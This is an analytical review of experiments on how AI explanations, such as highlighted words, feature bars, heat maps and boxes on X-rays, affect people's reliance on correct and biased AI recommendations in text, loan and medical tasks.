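The results on beer reviews suggest that highlighted words serve as an argument for the recommended answer. LIME finds the words that most favoured that answer, and a mixed review contains words that support either one. When the AI is wrong, the highlights therefore draw attention to real evidence for the wrong answer. If the display marks only those words, the evidence against the answer is left unmarked. A reader may see praise in the highlighted first sentence, agree that the review is positive and never reach the complaint at the end.

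A highlight can correctly show that a model relied on the praise and still give a misleading impression of the review, so greater faithfulness would not solve this problem. In content moderation, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that when a classifier wrongly flagged comments as toxic, SHAP sometimes attributed the decision to a single swear word or political term that was not toxic in context. A moderator who looked mainly at that word would see a reason to agree with the mistake.

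In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), people predicted incomes and classified biographies with an AI's help. Explanations that showed the importance of individual features made people rely on the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. When it was wrong, people who saw these explanations were less accurate than people who had no AI.

An image experiment, *Advancing Post Hoc Case Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (2023), found a similar but weaker effect on opinions. In one example, an image-recognition network labelled a picture "lemon" when the official answer was "pot pie". Highlighting the lemon's pulp showed participants which part of the picture had led to the network's answer, and made that answer seem more correct. Across a group of such ambiguous pictures, the average correctness rating rose from 2.83 to 3.04 with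 highlighting. The researchers chose this group after seeing the ratings and used a one-sided test, so the result needs confirmation. The highlight may have informed people as much as it misled them, since the picture did contain a lemon.

Random highlights on hotel reviews made people more likely to accept the AI's answer even though the words were not chosen to support it, so persuasion by evidence does not explain every result. The real highlights could also include words that counted against the answer, because Lai and Tan selected words by the size of their weights and ignored the direction. Participants may have taken the presence of highlights as a sign that the AI had examined the review carefully. With toxic comments, seeing the evidence made people less likely to agree that a comment was toxic. Highlights can therefore weaken a recommendation when readers can judge the marked words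 themselves and find them unconvincing.

### Highlights that let a person verify the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it helps a person verify the AI's recommendation. Its main example is a maze in which the AI says whether a route exists from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person has to trust the answer or solve the maze, which can take a long search. If the AI highlights a route, the person can quickly trace it to see whether it crosses a wall.

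Highlighted text can be enough to verify an AI's answer. If an AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence saying so in a trusted encyclopedia, that sentence confirms the answer. Fok and Weld contrast this with a film review that praises the special effects but later calls the film terrible. Highlighting the praise doesn't show that the review is positive, because the rest of the text can reverse that conclusion.

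An AI that is usually wrong can still be useful if people can verify its answers. Fok and Weld imagine one that identifies images correctly only 10 percent of the time, but whose explanations always let people tell whether its answer is right. Someone who is 80 percent accurate alone could accept the correct answers and solve the remaining 90 percent of cases unaided. Their expected accuracy would be 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82 percent. Explanations that only made the AI more persuasive would lower their accuracy.

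The value of a highlight also depends on the exact question. A valid route proves that the maze has a solution, but if the highlighted route is invalid, another may still work. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, one highlighted route helps little, because the person still has to find the routes to the other two. Similarly, in the abstracts that Ramírez and colleagues used, the phrase "aged 60 and older" can show that a study involved older adults, but no single phrase can rule that out.

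Developers often hope that a strange highlight, like the one on "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier, will warn people of a bad model. Fok and Weld accept that such warnings can help but argue that they seldom do. An AI often makes mistakes for plausible reasons, so no strange highlight appears. It can also reach the right answer for a bad reason, and a person who rejects that answer because of the highlight will be wrong. Even someone who avoids that mistake still has to solve the problem from the beginning.

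To support their argument, Fok and Weld classified 29 results from earlier studies. They judged that the explanation allowed verification in five, all of which showed complementary performance. Of the other 24, 21 did not show it. In the remaining three, people also achieved it with only recommendations and confidence scores, so the explanations may not have contributed. This pattern fits the theory, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the outcomes were known. At least two of the five studies used highlights, the maze study and a study of a trivia game in which, according to Bansal and colleagues, highlights showed how the question was connected with the evidence. Many of the unsuccessful studies also had an AI that was much more accurate than the participants, which made complementary performance difficult with any explanation.

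*Do Explanations Help Users Detect Errors in Open-Domain QA?* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) provides one of the five results and a more direct test. More than 500 crowdworkers decided whether to accept answers to factual questions from Dense Passage Retrieval, a system that searches Wikipedia for a passage containing the answer. Each person saw or heard 40 answers, half of them wrong. Some got only the answer and the system's confidence, and others also got a sentence or paragraph from the passage.

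Among people who listened to the answers, hearing the evidence sentence raised the share of correct decisions from 68.1 to 75.6 percent. Acceptance of wrong answers fell from 40 to 34 percent, and the reported figures imply that acceptance of right answers rose from about 76 to 85 percent. The evidence therefore helped listeners tell right answers from wrong ones, whereas highlights on the beer reviews had increased acceptance of both. People who read the evidence on a screen decided correctly 74.7 percent of the time with a sentence and 77.6 percent with a paragraph.

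This is good evidence that a relevant passage helps people check a fact, but it doesn't show that highlighting the passage would help. The groups with evidence had information that the confidence-only group lacked, whereas highlighting a review adds no new text. The selection of questions also made checking easier, because González and colleagues removed cases in which the system gave the right answer with evidence that did not support it. Those cases could have led people to reject correct answers.

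Even with this selection, people frequently accepted wrong answers on about 30 percent of the questions. In most of these cases, the evidence made the answer plausible without confirming it. For example, the system named Saint Anthony of Padua as the patron saint of adoptive parents and supplied a sentence saying he was a Portuguese priest and friar. Many people accepted the answer even though the sentence did not mention adoption.

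Other mistakes occurred when the evidence repeated words from the question. The system was asked how many baseball teams play in the National League and answered 30. Its evidence was a sentence about the 30 teams that play in the National League and American League, "with 15 teams in each league". Many participants accepted 30, although the sentence they were shown contained the correct answer.

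## Biographies with gendered or job-related words highlighted

In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) kept an AI's recommendations the same and changed which words it highlighted. Participants read short biographies from the internet and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher. They overrode the AI more often when it highlighted gendered words (such as "husband") than when it highlighted job-related words (such as "faculty"). But they were no better at telling its right recommendations from its wrong ones when the gendered words were highlighted.

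Recruiters use software to infer people's occupations from online text, and people it mislabels may never see suitable job advertisements. In 2019 research cited by Schoeffer and colleagues, classifiers mislabelled women surgeons more often than men surgeons, because most surgeons are men. Similar gaps appeared for professors and teachers.

### Two models with the same recommendations

The researchers trained two classifiers on the same biographies but gave each a different vocabulary, drawn from the 5,000 most common words. A word went on the job-related list if, for both men and women, it was more common in the biographies of professors or teachers than in those of any of 26 other occupations. The list had 543 words, including "faculty", "kindergarten" and "phd".

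For the gendered list, the researchers trained a separate model to predict a person's gender and kept the 5 percent of words that most influenced its predictions. These 214 words included pronouns, "husband" and "wife", but also "dance", "art" and "engineering". No word was on both lists.

Both classifiers used logistic regression, which adds up a fixed weight for each word and converts the total into a probability. The job-related model performed better, with an F1 score of 0.87 against 0.77. The models could disagree, so to get identical recommendations, the researchers searched 16,221 biographies that neither model had seen in training. They kept those of 50 to 100 words for which both models gave the same answer with similar probabilities, and dropped any for which either probability was above 80 percent. This left 690 biographies. The researchers then removed the obvious ones and those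 with many more highlighted words in one version than in the other, and voted on a final 14.

The researchers used LIME to select the words to highlight. Each model used only the words on its own list, so one display marked job-related words and the other marked gendered ones. Blue words counted towards "professor" and orange words towards "teacher", and deeper colours meant larger contributions. They picked simple models so that the highlights would be faithful.

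This selection allows a clean comparison, but the biographies are unusual. They come from the 4 percent for which the gendered words and the job-related words pointed to the same answer, and neither model predicted it with high confidence.

### Accuracy and overrides

The researchers recruited 600 lay people through Prolific, a website for online studies, and randomly assigned them to three equal groups. One group saw job-related highlights, one saw gendered highlights and one saw only the recommendations. Participants earned an average of £10.58 an hour, plus 5 pence for each correct answer, up to 70 pence.

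The AI was right about eight of the 14 people. Its six mistakes all followed the stereotype, as it labelled three women professors as teachers and three men teachers as professors. Six of the correct recommendations also matched the stereotype. The other two correctly identified a woman professor and a man teacher, and the researchers included them so that participants would not conclude that the AI simply went by gender. They placed both among the first five biographies because seeing too many mistakes early could have made participants rely on the AI less.

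The percentages that Schoeffer and colleagues report fit the 12 stereotypical recommendations, half of which were right. When an AI is right half the time, a group's accuracy is 50 percent plus half its discrimination. Accepting more or fewer recommendations therefore changes accuracy only if people also get better or worse at choosing which ones to accept. The last three rows of the table are calculated from the reported figures.

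| | No highlights | Job-related words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| All recommendations overridden | 40.4% | 39.0% | 43.5% |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 50.0% | 46.0% | 51.4% |
| Right recommendations overridden | 31.0% | 32.0% | 35.6% |
| Discrimination | 19 points | 14 points | 16 points |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.26). Participants who saw gendered highlights overrode 4.5 percentage points more of the AI's recommendations than those who saw job-related ones (p = 0.005), or about one extra override for every two people.

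Neither kind of highlight significantly changed the total number of overrides compared with no highlights. Gendered words raised it by 3.1 points (p = 0.08) and job-related words lowered it by 1.4 (p = 0.31). The 4.5-point difference between the two kinds of highlight is the sum of these small, opposite shifts, not the effect of adding gendered highlights to a plain recommendation.

Participants who saw highlights overrode more recommendations but were no better at choosing which ones to override. In both highlighted groups, they overrode about 1.4 wrong recommendations for every right one, compared with 1.6 in the group without highlights. The clearest difference from the group without highlights was harmful, as the gendered group overrode significantly more of the right recommendations (p = 0.012) and about the same share of the wrong ones.

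### One biography in both displays

An invented biography shows why gendered highlights can prompt overrides without improving them: "She publishes research on how children learn to read and works with students in Ohio. She lives with her husband and two dogs." Suppose both models give "teacher" a probability of 60 percent.

In the job-related display, "students" is deep orange and "research" is a paler blue. The participant sees two sensible clues and can tell that the AI gave more weight to the first. Whether she accepts the recommendation or decides that publishing research is the stronger clue, she is thinking about the woman's work.

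In the gendered display, "She" and "husband" are orange, and "research" and "students" have no colour. The AI appears to have called this person a teacher because she is a woman. The participant objects to that reason and answers "professor".

The override corrects a mistake if the woman is a professor, but creates one if she is a schoolteacher who writes about reading. The highlights are identical in both cases because the model's reason does not depend on her actual job. An orange "She" is good evidence that the AI reasoned badly, but the participant has to go back to "research" and "students", which appeared in all three versions, to find out whether it was wrong.

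### Perceived fairness and overrides

After the last biography, the two groups with highlights rated three statements from 1 to 5: that the AI's procedures were free of bias, that they upheld ethical and moral standards, and that it was fair to consider the highlighted words. The average rating was 3.53 with job-related highlights and 2.54 with gendered ones. Participants were randomly assigned to the displays, so the choice of highlighted words must have caused this difference.

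Participants who thought the AI was less fair overrode it more. Those who rated it least fair overrode 52 percent of its recommendations, and those who rated it most fair overrode 31 percent. If overrides rose evenly between these extremes, each one-point drop in perceived fairness would come with about five more percentage points of overrides. The two highlighting groups differed by one point in perceived fairness and 4.5 percentage points in overrides, so perceived fairness could account for the whole difference in overrides.

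It is less certain that perceived unfairness caused the overrides. Participants rated the AI's fairness at the end, so disagreeing with it on most of the biographies could have led them to rate it lower. In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary of the research from the University of Texas, Gallaga states that participants overrode the AI because they suspected gender bias. That is the most natural explanation, but the experiment did not vary people's suspicions separately from the highlights.

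Whatever the cause, people who rated the AI as less fair overrode it more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. As fairness ratings fell within the gendered group, overrides of right and wrong recommendations rose by about the same proportion. People who considered the AI unfair took less of its advice but were no better at spotting bad advice.

### Error rates for men and women

Schoeffer and colleagues measured the fairness of the final decisions by comparing participants' error rates for men and women. A smaller gap means mistakes affect men and women more equally.

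| Participants' errors | No highlights | Job-related words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men teachers called professors | 58.9% | 67.0% | 60.4% |
| Women teachers called professors | 39.9% | 47.1% | 44.2% |
| Gap for teachers | 19.0 points | 19.9 points | 16.2 points |
| Women professors called teachers | 41.3% | 41.1% | 36.6% |
| Men professors called teachers | 21.9% | 17.0% | 26.9% |
| Gap for professors | 19.3 points | 24.1 points | 9.7 points |

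With gendered highlights, the gap for professors was half as large as without highlights. Participants mislabelled women professors less often, by 4.7 percentage points, but men professors more often, by 5.0 points. Schoeffer and colleagues stress that this moved errors from women to men instead of removing them. The evidence is modest, because neither change was significant on its own (p = 0.083 and p = 0.078).

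The gap is a poor measure of judgement in this experiment. On the 12 biographies, the AI labelled all three male teachers as professors but none of the female teachers, a gap of 100 points. Every recommendation followed the stereotype, so overriding one tended to narrow the gap whether the recommendation was right or wrong. A participant who ignored the biographies and tossed a coin would on average have no gap, but would be right only half the time. Even without highlights, participants reduced the AI's gap to about 19 points.

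According to Schoeffer and colleagues, job-related highlights led people to reinforce stereotypes, and the results for men fit this description. Participants corrected fewer of the mistakes about men teachers (p = 0.011) and doubted fewer of the men who really were professors (p = 0.047). But they also called more women teachers professors (p = 0.013), which goes against the stereotype. A simpler description may be that these highlights made people readier to answer "professor" for everyone except women professors, whose results did not change. Perhaps the word "research" or "phd" highlighted in blue looks like strong evidence even in a schoolteacher's biography.

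The same figures change the explanation for the 4.5-point difference. Averaged over right and wrong recommendations, the gendered group's override rate was about 8 points higher than the job-related group's for men, but less than 1 point higher for women. So the difference between the two displays came more from people accepting the AI's recommendations for men when the highlights looked sensible than from people defending women when the highlights looked sexist.

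### When no gendered word is marked

The fairness ratings suggest that people treat a display without gendered words as a sign of a fair model. Participants rated the job-related model a full point fairer, even though both models gave the same recommendations for all 14 people and made the same six mistakes. The statements they rated were about the AI's procedures, and it is reasonable to prefer a procedure that ignores pronouns, but in this experiment that procedure did not improve outcomes for the women professors whom the AI called teachers.

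A model can pick up gender from words that do not look gendered. In the 2019 research on occupations, the gap in errors between men and women persisted after the researchers removed pronouns and other explicit signs of gender. Words that still reveal gender are proxies, which are features that stand in for a protected characteristic such as gender or race. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) gives postcodes, surnames and occupations as examples, and distinguishes single proxies from sets of features that act as a proxy together. A set would be especially hard to notice in highlighted text because each word gets its own colour, so the set could appear as scattered ordinary words in pale shades.

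Even the gendered list contained words related to jobs. A participant who saw "engineering" in blue could easily take it for a clue about the person's work, although it was on the list because it helped to predict gender.

### Gender and women's colleges in loan decisions

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) directly tested whether people notice a proxy. Their 350 participants predicted whether applicants for small loans would repay on time. The AI was again a logistic regression model, trained on real loans to which the researchers had added an invented gender and university for each applicant. They assigned the genders so that women repaid late more often than men, and some of the universities were women's colleges. One version of the model used gender and the other used only the university.

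Some participants saw a bar for each feature, blue if it counted towards repayment and red if it counted against. Like coloured words, the bars showed importance scores, but in a chart beside the feature names. In the first round, each participant judged ten applicants, five men and five women. The AI predicted that three of the men and two of the women would repay on time. Goyal and colleagues divided the share of women that each participant accepted by the share of men. For the AI alone, this ratio was 0.67.

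When the model used gender, the bars helped people recognise the bias, and participants who saw them rated the model as less fair than those who didn't. When the model used the university, the bars made no significant difference to the ratings. A red bar beside the name of a women's college reveals the bias only to someone who knows it is a women's college and makes the connection to gender.

Comments from two participants with bars show that they interpreted the proxy as a sign of college quality, mistaking the model's bias for information about the colleges. One wrote that a woman from a women's college "didn't go to a good college", and the other approved of a mixed university because it "is listed as a good one". Participants without bars used their own impressions, and one had "never heard of Kenyon College".

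In both versions, people shown the bars accepted fewer women than people who weren't, so the ratio fell. Their accuracy rose, but the researchers had made women repay late more often in the data, so following the bias could count as accurate.

Both experiments found that marking gender made the AI seem less fair. With the biographies, people also overrode the AI more often, but with the loans they moved closer to its biased decisions. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations help people rationalise a prediction. The difference in displays could also matter, because the gendered biographies had colour only on words from the gendered list, while the loan charts showed gender next to the loan amount, the applicant's occupation and other acceptable reasons. A participant could disapprove of the gender bar and still agree with the prediction because of the rest of the chart. Perceived unfairness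 therefore does not reliably lead to more overrides or to better ones.

Before a second round of ten applicants, the researchers told all participants that the AI had accepted women at about 65 percent of the rate for men, below the 80 percent that US anti-discrimination law uses as a warning level. Some participants whose model used the applicant's university also saw which colleges were associated with women.

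After these warnings, participants with bars for the university model accepted more women than before, and the ratio improved. Without bars, learning about both the bias and the colleges made people rate the model as less fair but did not significantly change the ratio. One participant without full information about the colleges suspected that Bryn Mawr was a women's college but did not know how to find discrimination in the charts.

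However, people who had both bars and warnings did not make significantly fairer decisions than people who had neither. The warnings seem to have undone the harm from the bars and added little beyond that. Everyone received some warning before the second round, so practice could also have contributed to the changes. Some participants deferred to the AI regardless, including one who wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

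### Better evidence of fairness

A highlighted gendered word doesn't necessarily mean that the model is unfair, either. A highlight on "she" shows that the model used the word, but not whether this helped or hurt women. Schoeffer and colleagues cite real cases in which using sensitive information left women or Black people better off. They also cite research in which people changed their minds about using such information after learning that it made error rates more equal between groups.

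Developers can also build models that use sensitive information without revealing it in the highlights. For these reasons, an employer who wants to know whether a classifier treats men and women equally should compare its error rates for the two groups over many biographies.

Schoeffer and colleagues suggest giving decision-makers that kind of information directly. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) later asked 48 lay people to grant or deny parole unaided, with an AI's recommendations, and with recommendations plus a graphic of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. Decisions made with the graphic showed significantly less sex and ethnic bias than unaided decisions.

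The graphic itself may have contributed little to the improvement in fairness. Fairness was only marginally better with the graphic than without it, and the researchers had deliberately balanced the recommendations in both conditions. The bias figures also came from a random number generator, so they could make people more careful but could not help them identify the wrong recommendations.

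## Heat maps for diagnosis when the AI is wrong

Highlighting gendered words made people doubt a classifier but did not help them find its mistakes. An unexpected highlight has a better chance of working as a warning in medicine, because clinicians know which parts of the body a disease affects. If an AI suggests pneumonia but its heat map covers the collarbones instead of the lungs, a doctor has good reason to discount the suggestion. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make their models' logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. In a randomised test, however, heat maps did not significantly reduce the harm from biased models, although a moderate benefit remains possible.

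### Sound and biased models

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly stop exchanging enough oxygen or carbon dioxide. Each description included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged separately whether the patient had pneumonia, whether the patient had heart failure, and whether the patient had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term narrowing of the airways.

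Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the AI's predictions with a heat map and 231 to see the predictions alone. The clinicians assessed the first two patients without AI and the next six with it. The last case came with advice from a hypothetical colleague, according to The Hospitalist.

For three of the six AI-assisted patients, the predictions came from a standard model. For the other three, they came from a model with a deliberate bias about one of the diagnoses. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, a copy of the trial's registration, lists three such biases, of which each clinician met only one:

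- Heart failure was always highly likely if the patient's body mass index was 30 or more.
- Pneumonia was always highly likely if the patient was 80 or older.
- COPD was always highly likely if the X-ray had gone through a particular image filter.

The predictions for the other two diagnoses still came from the standard model.

On an X-ray of a patient with pneumonia, the standard model's heat map coloured part of the lungs. The researchers made the biased model's heat maps with a network they had trained to predict age, which they presented to the clinicians as a predictor of pneumonia. Its heat maps coloured bones, whose density changes with age. In one example, the colour lay outside the lungs and the patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians still diagnosed it.

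Such a heat map is faithful but implausible, like the highlight on "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier. A clinician could have recognized the problem just by noticing that bones are the wrong place to look for pneumonia, without working out that the network was predicting age.

Without AI, the clinicians were right in 73 percent of their assessments. The table shows how much accuracy changed from that baseline. The figure for biased predictions with heat maps comes from AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

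| | Predictions only | Predictions with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | About −9 points |

### How much the heat maps could have helped

Jabbour and colleagues found that when the models were biased, clinicians who saw heat maps were 2.3 percentage points more accurate than those who did not (95 percent confidence interval, −2.7 to 7.2). The heat maps could therefore have made clinicians slightly less accurate or recovered almost two-thirds of the 11.3 points lost to the bias, but they probably did not recover all of them.

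Jabbour and colleagues predicted that heat maps would help clinicians recover part of the loss. The interval neither confirms nor excludes this. The figures don't justify the University of Michigan's claim that clinicians cannot catch bad advice even with an explanation. They do show that a hospital can't count on heat maps to protect patients from a biased model.

The averages also understate the harm. Each clinician made nine assessments with a biased model, three for each of three patients, so a loss of 11.3 points is about one extra mistake per clinician. Only three of the nine assessments concerned the diagnosis affected by the bias. If all the extra mistakes were on that diagnosis, accuracy on it fell by about 34 points. Across all nine assessments, the heat maps prevented about one mistake for every five clinicians.

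A drop of that size would not be unusual. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were always right, which gave readers reason to trust the later ones.

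The heat maps may have done so little because many of the clinicians did not know that an AI model could be systematically biased. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67 percent of them were unaware of this. A clinician who assumes that a model has learned real signs of disease may think that colour on the collarbones is a technical fault, or a subtle sign that only the AI can detect. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that clinicians may need more training with heat maps, or that a description in words would work better.

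Some of the biases may have been easier to see in the heat maps than others. If a heat map coloured the bones, clinicians could at least see that the colour was in the wrong place. The image filter changed the whole X-ray, so no single region could reveal it. A heat map for a COPD model that depended on the filter might still have coloured the lungs, which would have given clinicians no reason to object.

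A direct warning doesn't require people to interpret a heat map. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* reports three experiments in which people classified tissue samples for an invented disease with help from a biased AI. Warning them about the AI's errors made them less likely to adopt its bias. But someone has to know about a problem before they can warn others, and heat maps are appealing because they might reveal a problem nobody has found.

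### Strange heat maps and trust

Heat maps that look wrong can lower trust, at least among lay people. In *Modeling Reliance on XAI Indicating Its Purpose and Attention*, Maehigashi, Fukuchi and Yamada (2023) had participants judge whether a person in a picture was obese or drowsy. An AI gave its answer, and some participants also saw a Grad-CAM heat map. The researchers trained one set of models on pictures without backgrounds and another on pictures with backgrounds. The second set learned to use irrelevant details at the edges, and other participants had rated its heat maps as harder to interpret.

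The analysis of 209 participants separated the effect of showing any heat map from the effect of its interpretability. For drowsiness, the harder task, showing a heat map lowered trust, but trust rose with the map's interpretability. People who saw an obscure map therefore trusted the AI less than if they had seen no map, though a clear map could offset this drop.

This evidence for heat maps as warnings is weaker than it may seem. The trust scores came from questionnaires, and the AI was less accurate than people on both tasks, even when its maps were clear. Lay people can also see at once that a drowsy face should have colour near the eyes, but interpreting an X-ray takes training, and a hospital physician may be less sure where the colour should be.

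### Boxes and example images

In 2022, a team led from Johns Hopkins University compared two ways of explaining an AI's diagnoses of chest X-rays. The 220 participants were US physicians, 132 of them radiologists and the rest specialists in internal or emergency medicine. One group saw boxes around the regions that had supposedly informed the AI's diagnosis. The other saw a typical X-ray of the disease the AI had named, with a note that the AI had found the two images similar.

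The AI was fictitious. Radiologists prepared both kinds of explanation, so the boxes imitated importance highlights but did not come from a model. Each physician read eight X-rays, looking at each one unaided before seeing the advice, which was right for six and wrong for two.

| | Boxes | Example image |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
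| Seconds spent on right advice | 19.0 | 22.7 |
| Seconds spent on wrong advice | 19.6 | 23.5 |

When the advice was right, boxes led to significantly more correct diagnoses than example images. Most of the benefit came from two X-rays. With boxes, accuracy rose from 46 to 64 percent on a rib fracture and from 80 to 97 percent on a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest. A fracture is easy to miss among 24 ribs but easy to confirm once a box surrounds it, and an X-ray of another patient's fracture would not help a physician find it.

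Wrong advice was very harmful with either explanation. Only about a quarter of the final diagnoses made with it were correct, and the 2.5-point difference between the groups was not significant. When the advice was wrong, physicians did worse with boxes on four of the eight X-rays and slightly or clearly better on the other four.

These data are too few to show that boxes are safe. A rough calculation from the counts, which ignores that each physician gave several answers, puts the effect of boxes between an 11-point loss and a 6-point gain. With the observed figures, boxes would give better average accuracy than example images whenever the AI was right more than a quarter of the time. If the true loss were 11 points, that threshold would rise to about 59 percent.

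The researchers also measured "simple trust," which combines how closely a physician's final diagnosis agreed with the advice and how quickly the physician reached it. Fast agreement gives a high positive score, fast disagreement gives a negative one, and slow decisions give scores near zero. Simple trust was higher with boxes, whether the advice was right or wrong. The researchers interpret this as reliance without verification and warn that boxes could increase overreliance.

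But the score can rise without anyone accepting more wrong advice. If two physicians agree fully with a wrong diagnosis, one after 20 seconds and the other after 25, they score 5 and 4 percent per second for the same mistake. Since most physicians in both groups followed the wrong advice, shorter viewing times alone would raise the average score. The experiment is therefore good evidence that boxes made physicians decide faster, but much weaker evidence that boxes made them accept more wrong diagnoses.

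Physicians did not seem to notice these effects. The kind of explanation did not significantly change how useful they found the advice or how confident they were in their diagnosis. When the advice was right, physicians outside radiology benefited from boxes only if the AI reported high confidence, while radiologists benefited only if it reported low confidence. The researchers suggest that boxes shown with high confidence swayed the less expert physicians, and that radiologists were especially sceptical of example images shown with low confidence.

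This experiment shows that marked regions can work better than example images, but not whether either is better than no explanation, because no group saw the advice without one.

### Adding heat maps to a recommendation

Two other experiments included that comparison, and in both the recommendation produced nearly all of the gain. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 percent alone, 87.7 percent with the AI's prediction, and 88.5 percent when they also saw a heat map from SmoothGrad, a method that averages gradient maps over many slightly altered copies of an image. The increase from adding the heat map was not significant. The surgeons went through the three conditions in that order, so practice could have improved their later scores, which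 makes the lack of a clear gain stronger evidence that the heat maps added little.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) found the same pattern with skin lesions. Among 109 clinicians, AI support raised balanced accuracy, the average of a clinician's accuracy on melanomas and on harmless lesions, from 66.2 to 72.3 percent. Adding explanations brought no significant further change (p = 0.34), but it did raise trust and confidence. A hospital that surveyed its staff might therefore conclude that the explanations were helping, despite no significant improvement in accuracy.

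Explanations can have opposite effects when the AI is right and when it is wrong, and average accuracy can hide this, as it did with beer reviews. So neither result rules out that the explanations influenced which recommendations clinicians accepted.

### Where intensive-care physicians looked

If clinicians use explanations to check doubtful advice, they should look at the explanations more when the advice is unsafe. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, tested this with 19 intensive-care physicians. Each wore eye-tracking glasses in a simulated hospital room with a mannequin as the patient, an experimenter as the nurse, a vital-signs monitor and a paper chart.

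The physicians chose doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for a patient with sepsis. Too much or too little of either can be fatal. A screen then showed a fictitious AI's recommended doses, which were safe in some scenarios and unsafe in others, and the physicians could change their own.

Four explanations appeared on the screen at the same time:

- examples from the AI's training data
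- information about mortality
- the importance of each feature of the patient
- the difference in Q value, a number that estimates how good the eventual outcome of an action will be

Only the third is close to an importance highlight, and none was a heat map on a medical image.

The physicians looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe. Their eyes paused on it an average of 962 times in unsafe scenarios and 704 times in safe ones (p = 0.002). Almost all of the increase was on the recommended doses. Pauses on the explanations averaged 94 in unsafe scenarios and 75 in safe ones, but this difference was not significant. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not appear to protect the physicians from unsafe advice.

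This conclusion is tentative because the experiment included so few physicians. Pauses rose by 25 percent on the explanations and by 37 percent on the screen as a whole, so the proportional increases were not very different. Nagendran and colleagues calculated afterwards that the experiment was too small to detect a difference for the explanations. Physicians may have looked somewhat harder at the explanations when the advice was unsafe.

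Even a clear increase would not have shown that the explanations helped, because a physician can recognise a dangerous dose from the number itself. The amount of gaze was also not strongly related to how far physicians moved their doses towards the AI's.

The physicians' opinions of the explanations were also a poor guide to what they looked at. They rated the training examples lowest, at 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 3.2 for the explanations in general. Yet relative to their size on the screen, the training examples attracted the most gaze of the four explanations, at 6.1 times the level expected by chance, while feature importance attracted the least, at 3.3 times. The physicians may have looked at the training examples for longer because they found them confusing.

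### Heat maps that ignore the model

A strange heat map can warn a clinician only if the map depends on what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing a network's weights with random numbers. Weights are the numbers a network adjusts during training, and they hold everything it has learned, so the randomised network has the same structure but can't recognise anything.

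The researchers removed what the network had learned one layer at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back towards the image. After each layer, they made a new heat map and compared it with the original. One measure was rank correlation, which is high if the two maps rank the pixels in nearly the same order of importance. A heat map that reflects what the network has learned should change a great deal as the learning disappears, since a map that stays the same would look the same for a good model and a useless one.

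Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed the test, but guided backpropagation failed. This gradient method discards negative signals as it works back through the network. Its maps hardly changed when the researchers scrambled the upper layers, where a network combines simple shapes into objects. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without identifying the objects in it.

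On a chest X-ray, a map of this kind could trace the ribs and the border of the heart whatever the model had learned, even if it had learned to predict age rather than diagnose disease. Because the map would look detailed and anatomically sensible, a clinician could take it as evidence that the model had used the right structures.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with randomly shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise its training images but cannot learn what a shoe or a handwritten 3 looks like. A faithful map for that network should differ from the map for one trained on the correct labels, but some methods again produced similar maps for both.

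In *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021) tested eight heat-map methods by scrambling the weights of networks for chest X-rays. Five methods failed the test on a dataset of collapsed lungs and two failed it on a dataset of pneumonia, so the same method can pass for one disease and fail for another. The heat maps were also worse at locating the disease than networks trained to mark it, and every method failed at least one of the researchers' criteria.

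A method can pass the test without being faithful. One that coloured pixels at random would give a different map each time, so it would look very sensitive to the scrambling. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that uninformative maps can score well. They also found a reason a faithful map might change only partly. If the scrambling starts at the output, parts of the network that responded strongly to the image tend to keep a strong influence on the result even after the layers above them become random. The test is more useful for identifying suspect methods than for ranking the ones that pass.

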